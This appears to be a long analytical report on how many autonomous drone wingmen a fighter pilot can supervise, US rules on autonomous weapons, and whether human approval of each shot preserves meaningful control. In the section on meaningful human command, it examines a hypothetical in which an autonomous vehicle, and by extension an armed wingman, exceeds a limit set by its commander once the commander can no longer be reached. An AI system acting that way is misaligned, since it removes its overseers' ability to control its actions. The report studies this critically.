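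A pilot who trusts a wingman too little wastes time checking it. Checking every 30 seconds instead of every 90 cuts the fan-out in the earlier example from four to two, even if the wingman is working perfectly. Too much trust inflates the fan-out. If the pilot ignores the wingman for 210 seconds at a time, the formula gives eight, although nobody is checking whether the wingman still performs acceptably. Olsen and Goodrich noticed this difficulty when they measured neglect time from users' behavior, because users who distrust a robot intervene sooner.

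Trust also changes with experience. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a person secretly played an autonomous member of a drone crew. Trust in this supposed machine was lower in teams that performed badly, and it fell over time.

Rebensky and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between their four versions. But before the analysis they removed six people whose trust ratings were far from average, or who took their own pictures to check on the drones unusually often or rarely. Removing outliers is common, but in a study of trust it may exclude the people who trust a machine far too much or too little.

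### Supervising drones while flying

Most of these participants had nothing else to do, whereas a fighter pilot must supervise wingmen with the attention left over from flying. Cummings and Mitchell report that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If flying, watching the radar and talking on the radio take up 40 per cent of the pilot's time, 30 per cent is left for wingmen. A wingman that works alone for 90 seconds and then needs the pilot's attention for 30 takes up 25 per cent, so the pilot can supervise one rather than four.

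German researchers in Munich, including Johann Uhrmann and Axel Schulte, studied this problem in military helicopters. *Managing Cockpit Crew Excess Task Load in Military Manned-Unmanned Teaming Missions* (Maiwald, Rauschert and colleagues, 2011) warns that managing several drones while flying a military mission places extreme demands on the crew. The Munich group let the crew give each drone a high-level order, such as scouting a route. Assistant software in the helicopter estimated how busy the crew was and stepped in before they became overloaded. German helicopter pilots who tried the system had less work and performed better. But a helicopter's commander can supervise the drones while another pilot flies, which isn't possible in a single-seat fighter.

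Heilemann and Schulte later tested such help with German Air Force pilots (*Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System*). The assistant could give a hint, simplify the planning problem or take over the planning. Taking over saves the most time but presumably leaves the pilot knowing the least about the new plan.

The closest published match to a CCA mission is an experiment by the simulator company CAE. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience flew an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet. In each of four missions, lasting up to 15 minutes, they had to destroy air-defence radars and ignore decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible targets. In some missions the score was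 misleading, and participants could catch the mistake only by opening the data from individual drones. In others, fishing boats turned hostile and they had to fly around them.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet. Scielzo and Lin conclude that these ratings are useful for diagnosing problems with trust, and that some of their measures predict both trust and performance. They compared good advice with bad advice, always with four drones. The experiment therefore can't show whether four is better or safer than two, only that researchers consider four a reasonable number to test.

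US Navy pilots in simulated F-35s have also used tablets to direct several CCAs at once, according to *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (Fletcher, 2026). The Navy called the exercise a success but gave no figures for workload or mistakes.

Asking pilots how busy they felt may not be enough either, because a report that four wingmen felt manageable is weak evidence of how well the pilot managed them. In *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters*, aircrews practised working with drones in virtual reality, and some received extra cognitive training. The extra training improved performance, but perceived workload fell by a similar amount in both groups.

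### A tablet, a built-in display or voice

Fighter pilots already had a lot to handle before wingmen arrived. Roza, in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*, quotes a description of the F-16, whose head-up display shows 20 pieces of information and whose stick has switches offering about 16 choices. Pilots call being overwhelmed by data "helmet fire" (Metcalfe, 2025, *Wired Wingmen*). Britt Hurst, a former F-15C pilot who works for Collins Aerospace, told Roza that he couldn't say how many years it would take to turn a trained fighter pilot into what is essentially an air battle manager. Collins was developing software to help pilots with this job, so it has an interest in the answer.

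A tablet is presumably the quickest way to add drone controls to an old fighter, because the aircraft's displays don't have to be redesigned. But the pilot has to look down and touch the right part of a screen in an aircraft that may be turning hard. SlashGear reports that the vice president of advanced programmes at General Atomics, a drone manufacturer, called it really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. For the second F-22 flight with the MQ-20, in February 2026, the company replaced the tablet-based setup with software that ran on the fighter itself, including a pilot interface from Autonodyne. SlashGear calls this more seamless, but nobody has published a comparison of pilots' performance with the two.

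*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display for managing several drones from a future fighter, which the German Aerospace Center designed with help from fighter pilots. Software proposes plans and the pilot chooses between them. The display normally shows only a map, an overall chance of success, and a few grey icons for factors such as timing and risk to the drones. An icon turns yellow or red when something is wrong, and the pilot can select it for details.

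In an example from Ernst and colleagues, eight drones are about to attack an airfield when a new missile system appears near the runway. The chance of success drops to 40 per cent, two icons turn red, and the software shows two plans side by side. One plan might achieve more but risk more drones. The pilot chooses between them instead of calculating routes, which is a sensible division of work, but has no quick way to check whether the 40 per cent is right. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the display with fighter pilots, so the example is not evidence that one pilot can supervise eight drones.

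Voice commands let pilots keep their hands on the controls and their eyes outside, but they compete with a radio that may already be busy, and the software may misrecognize them. Some designs use a cursor instead. According to *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, researchers are still working out the relative benefits of touch, voice and cursor control. Scielzo and Lin argue that interfaces combining several kinds of input are more flexible and robust than those limited to one, usually touch. For instance, a pilot could call a play by voice and correct its area on a screen when there is time.

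### What ratio the evidence supports

The number of drones one pilot can supervise depends largely on the kind of order. The table uses the fan-out reasoning to estimate this number for four kinds of order, assuming the pilot can spend 30 per cent of their time on wingmen. The times are invented but plausible, and they exclude waiting time.

| Order | Wingman works alone for | Attention it then needs | Share of the pilot's time | Wingmen the pilot can supervise |
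|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to this waypoint | 30 s | 10 s | 25% | 1 |
| Investigate unclear contacts, with the pilot judging each | 60 s | 30 s | 33% | 0 |
| Hold a patrol station | 5 min | 20 s | 6% | 4 |
| Survey an area and report at the end | 10 min | 30 s | 5% | 6 |

A result of zero means that the pilot could not supervise even one wingman without neglecting the fighter or making the wingman wait. Estimates for the same pilot and aircraft can therefore be as high as six wingmen or as low as zero, which may partly explain why published estimates differ.

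In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, an Air Force official named Kunkel says pilots can control more CCAs than expected because fairly simple software has reduced their workload. The magazine notes that in 2022 the Mitchell Institute had suggested six or seven CCAs per fighter. Kunkel may be right, particularly about long, routine tasks, but the Air Force has not published the data behind his claim.

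The public evidence supports smaller numbers. In the October 2026 flight, one F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In earlier studies that Rebensky and colleagues cite, people tracked targets better with two drones than with one but had difficulty with three or more. Participants who only supervised could work with four, though they missed some of the software's mistakes.

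On this evidence, one wingman per pilot is a reasonable limit for orders that need frequent decisions, such as identifying contacts. Two seems plausible for patrols and escorts that use well-practised plays. Four may work on long surveys while little happens, but simulator studies have not yet shown that a pilot can cope when two of the four need help at once. No public experiment supports six or more for a pilot who is also flying an aircraft.

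These limits assume that each wingman needs separate attention. If four wingmen can take one order as a group and divide the work among themselves, the pilot might supervise them almost as easily as one. The pilot would lose that advantage if each wingman then reported its problems separately.

The number of drones also has to suit the busiest part of the mission, not the average. Supervising four surveys might take only a fifth of the pilot's time until two wingmen find possible missile launchers in the same minute. An air force could handle such peaks by temporarily handing some of the wingmen to someone else, such as an operator on a radar aircraft like the Australian Wedgetail.

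## Which decisions to use force do the rules leave to a human?

Written rules govern a wingman's orders most closely when those orders can end in a missile launch. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It is an internal policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

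The directive covers armed aircraft and guided weapons that can select targets automatically. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, so it does not limit how autonomous a wingman that carries only sensors can be.

### Three classes of weapon system

The directive classes weapons by who selects the target, which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack.

- **Semi-autonomous:** the designers intend the weapon to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.
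- **Autonomous:** once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous:** the weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. The first comparison is imprecise because a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need approval at the moment of firing. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, choose when to fire and guide the missile. A semi-autonomous wingman can therefore do nearly everything in an attack except choose the target.

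### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) says the revision kept this wording from the 2012 version, and calls that a missed opportunity to clarify it.

The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by American diplomats at the United Nations that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon's surroundings. For example, a crew planning to bomb a bridge may have hours, but a gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles has only seconds to act, so a human couldn't consider each missile separately.

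The directive does not require a human in the loop. It sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. When the revision came out, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted an explanation that the directive sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive differently. One claims in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe practice fairly, but it isn't in the directive's text. Just Security knew of no reports that the US military uses fully autonomous weapons to attack, although the Pentagon has not directly denied it.

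The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Its controls must also show clearly which actions the human performs and which the system performs.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put it into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They examine how the weapon provides for human judgement, the risk it poses to people and objects that are not targets, its tests and its legal review. At the second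 review, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Unless an exemption applies, a single autonomous mode brings the whole aircraft under review, even if pilots rarely use it. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This could complicate Shield AI's plan to update wingman software overnight. If the wingman had an approved autonomous mode, someone would have to decide before each flight whether the latest change was "substantial".

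Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons for the local defence of a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against materiel
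- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would presumably include many jammers

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The rule about human judgement and the duty to follow the law of war still apply under a waiver. LawAI lists a provision on the waiver among the notable parts of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them.

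### The missing clause on lost communications

Under the 2012 directive, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised human had not already selected. The 2023 text does not contain this rule.

The definitions still have much the same effect. A wingman designed to choose new targets after losing contact would be an autonomous weapon, and would need senior review unless an exemption applied. The explicit instruction to designers is gone, but this probably matters less than it seems, because officials could approve autonomous weapons under the 2012 version too.

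A target that the pilot selected before the link failed remains selected, so the wingman may continue the attack. The directive sets no fixed time limit on a selection. If the wingman can no longer keep within the intended time or area, it has to stop the attack, because it can't get further input from the pilot without the link.

### Four orders to an armed wingman

The table applies the directive to four orders given to a hypothetical wingman that carries air-to-air missiles and whose software could in principle find, identify and attack aircraft by itself. The third and fourth orders each appear in two versions, because a small change in either order puts the wingman in a different class.

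| Order | Who selects the target | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Survey this area and report aircraft | Nobody; the wingman may not fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Engage that aircraft | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| Engage any aircraft of this group (a flight of four that the pilot points out) | The pilot selects the group; the software chooses the order of attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Engage any aircraft of this type | The software | Autonomous |
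| Defend this station, but ask before each shot | The pilot, after a suggestion from the software | Semi-autonomous |
| Defend this station, and fire unless the pilot objects | The software | Operator-supervised autonomous |

The change from a group to a type matters because the directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group, but explicitly excludes a general class or type of target. In the station example, the wingman becomes autonomous when it no longer has to wait for the pilot's answer, because a pilot who says nothing for ten seconds has not selected a target, even if they were watching and agreed.

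The definitions conflict slightly even for the survey, which looks like the simplest case. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous one is "intended" to engage only what the operator selects. A wingman that could attack by itself if a software setting didn't prevent it arguably fits both. Just Security describes a similar case in Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack but wait for an operator's decision. It concludes that both a weapon's technical ability and the choice to let it act matter. On that reading, the surveying wingman is semi-autonomous, and commanders are responsible for ensuring that nobody changes the setting without approval.

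"Engage that aircraft" is a clear order as long as the wingman can track the aircraft. The YFQ-44A's missile firing in July 2026 followed such an order. But suppose the target flies behind a mountain at 250 m/s and the wingman loses it for 40 seconds. The target could be anywhere within 10 km of where it disappeared, an area of about 314 km². If the wingman then finds an aircraft in that area, its software has to determine whether it is the target. The directive allows software to identify and track targets, but it gives no standard for how certain the identification must be.

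Groups of targets are harder because they can split up. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, and who would be responsible if they hit the wrong vehicles. Aircraft can scatter much faster. Two minutes after a flight of four splits up at 250 m/s, two of them could be 60 km apart with other aircraft between them.

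For the station, the main uncertainty is whether an exemption applies. If the pilot wants the wingman to hold the station to protect a tanker and its crew, the wingman might be exempt as a defence for a crewed aircraft. But that exemption covers only local defence against sudden or massed attacks, and a block of sky 60 km by 30 km is hard to call local. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't have this limit, so a wingman that hadn't gone through senior review could arguably still fire at aircraft threatening another wingman on the station, as long as the pilot could stop it.

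Both exemptions cover only materiel. An enemy fighter is equipment, but it usually has a pilot inside, and the directive doesn't specify how to treat that case. Both exemptions also require that a human be able to intervene, which jamming can prevent. A wingman built to keep choosing targets when jamming cuts off its operator would be hard to fit into either exemption.

The Air Force avoids most of these problems because its own, stricter rule lets only a human operator decide to release a CCA's weapons. The rule seems to keep the aircraft semi-autonomous, although the directive would let the Air Force seek approval for more autonomy.

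### What an order can settle under the law of armed conflict

Anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must also follow the law of armed conflict. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out its main rules on attacks. The United States hasn't joined the treaty but accepts versions of the three basic rules:

- **Distinction:** attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects.
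- **Proportionality:** don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

These duties fall on people. The law doesn't expressly require a human to approve each shot, but the people who order an attack must know enough about it to make these judgements. They can make some of them in advance, when they give a high-level order. The table uses an order to defend a station over open sea as its example.

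| Rule | What the order can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Enemy military aircraft are lawful targets | Whether a particular radar contact is one |
| Proportionality | A falling wreck would probably harm no civilians in this area | Whether a ship or an airliner has since come close |
| Precautions | The weapon, the area and the time limit | Whether new information means that the attack must stop |

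Tighter limits make an order's risks easier to judge in advance. Suppose airliners stray into the patrol area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one enters during a two-hour patrol is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. If the order expires after 20 minutes, the chance is about 3 per cent. The wingman still needs to recognise an airliner, but the commander has greatly reduced the chance of hitting one by mistake.

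How much a commander can decide in advance also depends on the kind of target. An air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, so a commander can name it as a target in advance with some confidence. A lorry may be carrying ammunition or civilian goods, so an order to attack lorries on a certain road would leave nearly all of the judgement about distinction until the wingman found one.

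A human can't decide in advance whether the duty to stop an attack will apply, because that depends on information that arrives later. If the link has failed, the pilot may learn that a contact is an airliner but be unable to tell the wingman. The wingman's own sensors and software would then be the only check on the attack.

### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, required the Pentagon to produce a new version of the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The Pentagon had apparently not published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The memorandum also requires a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

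NSPM-11 doesn't specify which decisions to use force must stay with a human. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That describes a human on the loop more than one who approves each action. The new directive could be stricter, but the memorandum doesn't require that.

It also orders the government to make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. This followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Under this rule, a wingman's software supplier presumably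 couldn't enforce stricter limits on firing than the government's.

In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) added that an enemy might provoke such accidents in the hope that an allied country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory. He requested answers by 26 June, but had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

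Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, though he thought it could be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do something like that in its draft of the annual defence bill. As Liang reports, the draft would turn the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to:

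- allow human supervision
- have a way for people to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- keep records of how they selected targets

The draft would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which make up much of the information missing from public accounts of wingman tests. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

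The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Its draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS points out, doesn't detail what that judgement would look like. The draft's requirements on supervision and manual control could affect a wingman more than that phrase does, because jamming can make both impossible. The House version of the defence bill gives the Pentagon more freedom than the committee's draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on the design and safety of these weapons, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

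The House and Senate had not agreed on a final text of the bill by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, partly because Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

Bloomberg News also found that the Pentagon had quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April. Its report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a chapter on the future that describes a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". These are predictions about what the armed forces may need and don't authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns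 against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

In September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Senate draft contains a similar proposal, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the House bill does not. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines on careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but none on who may decide to fire.

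### The October audit

The rules also depend on people applying them. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

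The audit concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09, and it covered a small sample of ten out of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage. But the directive separately requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI, so weak support for responsible AI work could affect weapons too. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing and to clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees the work, but had done neither by 22 October.

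### Other countries and the UN talks

The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended a new treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to military targets, limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and require human supervision. A wingman defending a station over empty sea for 20 minutes might satisfy these limits, but one hunting for lorries near a town could not.

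Britain said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American wording. Australia has argued that existing law is enough if armed forces apply it properly. In its view, humans control a weapon through a series of steps, from design and legal review to training and rules of engagement, so approval of each shot is only one possible form of control.

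China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly. A weapon meets the definition only if, among other things, humans cannot stop it once it starts. A wingman that defended a station by itself would be autonomous under the American directive, but China's proposed ban would not cover it as long as someone could recall it.

These differences have slowed talks at the United Nations, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. The expert group was still working on a draft text in 2025, and its mandate ran until the conventional weapons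 treaty's review conference in November 2026. By summer 2026, Just Security judged that the core goals had not been met, largely because governments disagreed about how to define the weapons.

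## Does human approval of each shot keep human judgement in control?

The US Air Force holds that a wingman may fly and search by itself because a person still decides whether to use lethal force. In February, the Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) said only that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions". In July 2026 the Air Force went further, saying that this person also "maintains command and control of the platform at all times".

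American generals expressed a similar view in November 2022, before the prototypes existed. TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* quotes Major General Scott Jobe, then head of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command: "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things." Jobe said the service saw no path "right now" to a capability that was effective in war and also respected American values and the law of armed conflict. Better technology could remove that objection. The 2026 statement instead calls human oversight a "foundational principle" and gives no time limit.

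The rule lets a named person refuse a shot for any reason, including one no engineer thought of, and it lets investigators check whether a missile was ever fired without approval. It also works under jamming, since a wingman that can't get approval doesn't fire. The promise of command and control "at all times" is harder to keep, because an operator without a radio link must rely on the limits and lost-link routine that planners set before take-off.

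### How earlier choices shape the shot

The main objection is that the pilot approves a shot only after software has chosen where to look, which contacts to report, how to label them and how urgent they are. In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said the Air Force would collect data from a great many sensors, "try to make some sense out of that", and pass the result to the person who makes the lethal decisions (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Cropsey wants the decision to be largely intuitive so that the pilot doesn't drown in data, but software can only simplify a complicated situation by leaving out information.

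Wood and colleagues say such software may weaken judgement through framing effects, where people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented, and automation bias, where people favour a machine's suggestion.

In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. According to the British inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. They fired because they thought they were defending themselves.

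Now suppose that a fighter pilot is guarding a tanker over the sea. The pilot keeps the fighter's radar off to avoid detection and orders a wingman to patrol to the east, watch for threats and ask before firing. A business jet approaches the tanker at 250 m/s with a broken transponder, the radio that tells others what an aircraft is. The wingman's software makes six choices before the pilot makes one:

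| Point | What the software does | What the pilot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Points the radar mostly north-east, where the planners' map shows the enemy, and first detects the jet 120 km from the tanker | The start of the flight, at a civilian airport in the south-east |
| Which contacts to report | Leaves out an airliner 10 km behind the jet, because its transponder works | The knowledge that a stray missile could hit an airliner |
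| When to report | Waits three minutes until its identification is over 80 per cent certain | Three minutes, in which the jet flies 45 km |
| What to call it | Labels the jet "probable hostile fighter, 86%" | The other possible identities and the reasons for the figure |
| How much time is left | Starts a 60-second countdown | The chance to question the assumed range of the enemy's missiles |
| What to offer | Shows "fire" and "do not fire" | The option of going to look |

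The 86 per cent depends on an assumption the pilot can't see. Suppose a hostile fighter is six times as likely as a civilian aircraft to show the jet's speed, height and silence. If the software assumes that both are equally common among silent aircraft in the area, the chance of a fighter is 6/7, or 86 per cent. If only one silent aircraft in ten is hostile, the odds are 6 × 1/9, or 2 to 3, which gives a 40 per cent chance from the same evidence.

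The countdown also depends on the range from which the software assumes a fighter could fire. The jet is 75 km from the tanker when the pilot gets the report. The software assumes a range of 60 km, so the pilot has the 60 seconds it takes the jet to fly the remaining 15 km. With an assumed range of 40 km, the pilot would have had 140 seconds.

By then it is also too late for the wingman to get close enough to photograph the jet. They are 40 km apart, and at a combined speed of 450 m/s they would take 89 seconds to meet. If the wingman had set off when its radar first detected the jet, 85 km away, it could have photographed the jet at close range after 189 seconds, with about 50 seconds to spare.

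The missile left only after the pilot pressed "fire", and each of the software's choices was defensible. But the pilot approved the shot believing there was a hostile fighter and a minute to respond, when there was no such fighter.

Pilots have always relied on other people's reports, as defenders of the official position can fairly point out. Ground controllers also choose which contacts to mention and what to call them, and in this example humans drew the threat map and set the 80 per cent threshold. But a pilot can ask a controller how sure they are and why, and hear hesitation in the answer. A display could give some of this information by showing the second most likely identity, where the track began and any airliner near the line of fire. The pilot would still need time to read it, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that busy people check less than they should.

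### Tracking and tracing

Approval is supposed to preserve what is usually called "meaningful human control", a term with no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes four common features of existing definitions from earlier reviews: trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene in time, predictable and well-tested equipment, and accountability throughout the weapon's life. The interception could meet most of these criteria on paper. The pilot was trained and could have refused, the software had passed its tests, and a log recorded the approval.

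The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, which asks whether an action came from a process that responds to reasons and belongs to the person. They adapted this into two conditions for systems made up of people and machines:

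- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

One way to test tracking is to change a morally important fact and see whether the system behaves differently. The pilot has two relevant reasons, protecting the tanker and not killing civilians. If the business jet were a real fighter, also silent and at the same speed and height, the software would produce the same label, countdown and pair of buttons. The system responds to the danger to the tanker but not to the presence of civilians, so it fails the test. The pilot's approval doesn't fix this, because the pilot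 sees the same screen in both cases. An early report and a photograph would have made the two screens different.

The tracing condition also fails, though less clearly, because each person understood only part of the situation. The pilot didn't know about the assumption behind the 86 per cent. The planner who entered it knew nothing about that day's air traffic, and the engineer who wrote the reporting rule didn't foresee that waiting would use up the time for a closer look. A commander who knew about all three, and had agreed to answer for them, could have satisfied the condition.

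On this account, approval of each shot is not enough for meaningful control, and it may not always be necessary. A wingman that could fire without approval, but only at objects flying faster than any crewed aircraft, might track the relevant reasons better than the system in the example.

The account gives no standard for how responsive a system has to be, and no software or human pilot responds to every relevant fact. It also leaves unclear whose reasons count if the commander cares more about the tanker and the pilot more about the unknown aircraft. The two conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults in a design than for setting a legal threshold.

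### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues would have humans exercise judgement mainly when giving the order. They regard meaningful human control as a form of micro-management, at odds with the reason for building autonomous machines. Under "meaningful human command", a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them. This follows mission command, the practice in many Western armed forces of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who compared such limits to the instructions patients leave in case they can't speak for themselves.

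Their example is an invented casualty evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, enemy missiles keep helicopters away, and a commander gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one with moderate cover. The commander also tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the plan back and sets off.

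The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends the commander a request, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

The story shows how an order can contain priorities, limits and instructions to report back. In the interception, such an order could have required the wingman to report silent aircraft at once and photograph them before proposing a shot. The pilot would then have been able to exercise judgement while there was still time.

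But in their story, Hepworth and colleagues assume the hardest parts, which are that the vehicle interprets a spoken order correctly, estimates risk accurately and has passed certification for this kind of mission. The vehicle also uses no force. They rate commander's intent as suitable for machines, up from "yes and no" in an earlier assessment. They base this rating on recent progress in AI, a review of the literature and their own story, in which they decided that the vehicle would succeed. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's "understanding".

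The detour is the most worrying part if the machine is armed. The vehicle exceeds a limit when nobody can stop it, because it judges that the purpose matters more. Suppose the pilot had ordered the wingman to protect the tanker, but to ask before firing if it was less than 95 per cent certain. If the wingman lost the link and treated this limit as the vehicle treats its 5 per cent limit, it would fire at 86 per cent certainty. An armed version would have to separate absolute limits from flexible ones. The example from Hepworth and colleagues doesn't do this, though they could reply that machines should act only within certified bounds and that a commander can make some limits absolute.

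### When approval is too slow or impossible

Critics of requiring approval for each shot can argue that it takes too long. If eight missiles are flying towards the tanker at 1,000 m/s and the wingmen detect them 50 km away, the pilot has 50 seconds to respond. If the pilot needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot, only five can be approved in that time, and three missiles get through even if every shot hits.

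Jamming makes this worse, because an enemy can disarm a wingman that needs a radio message to fire by blocking the message. Hepworth and colleagues add that constant supervision gives an enemy more to attack, because the system then depends on an uninterrupted link. If the other side's aircraft don't wait for approval, the side that waits may lose crews it could have saved.

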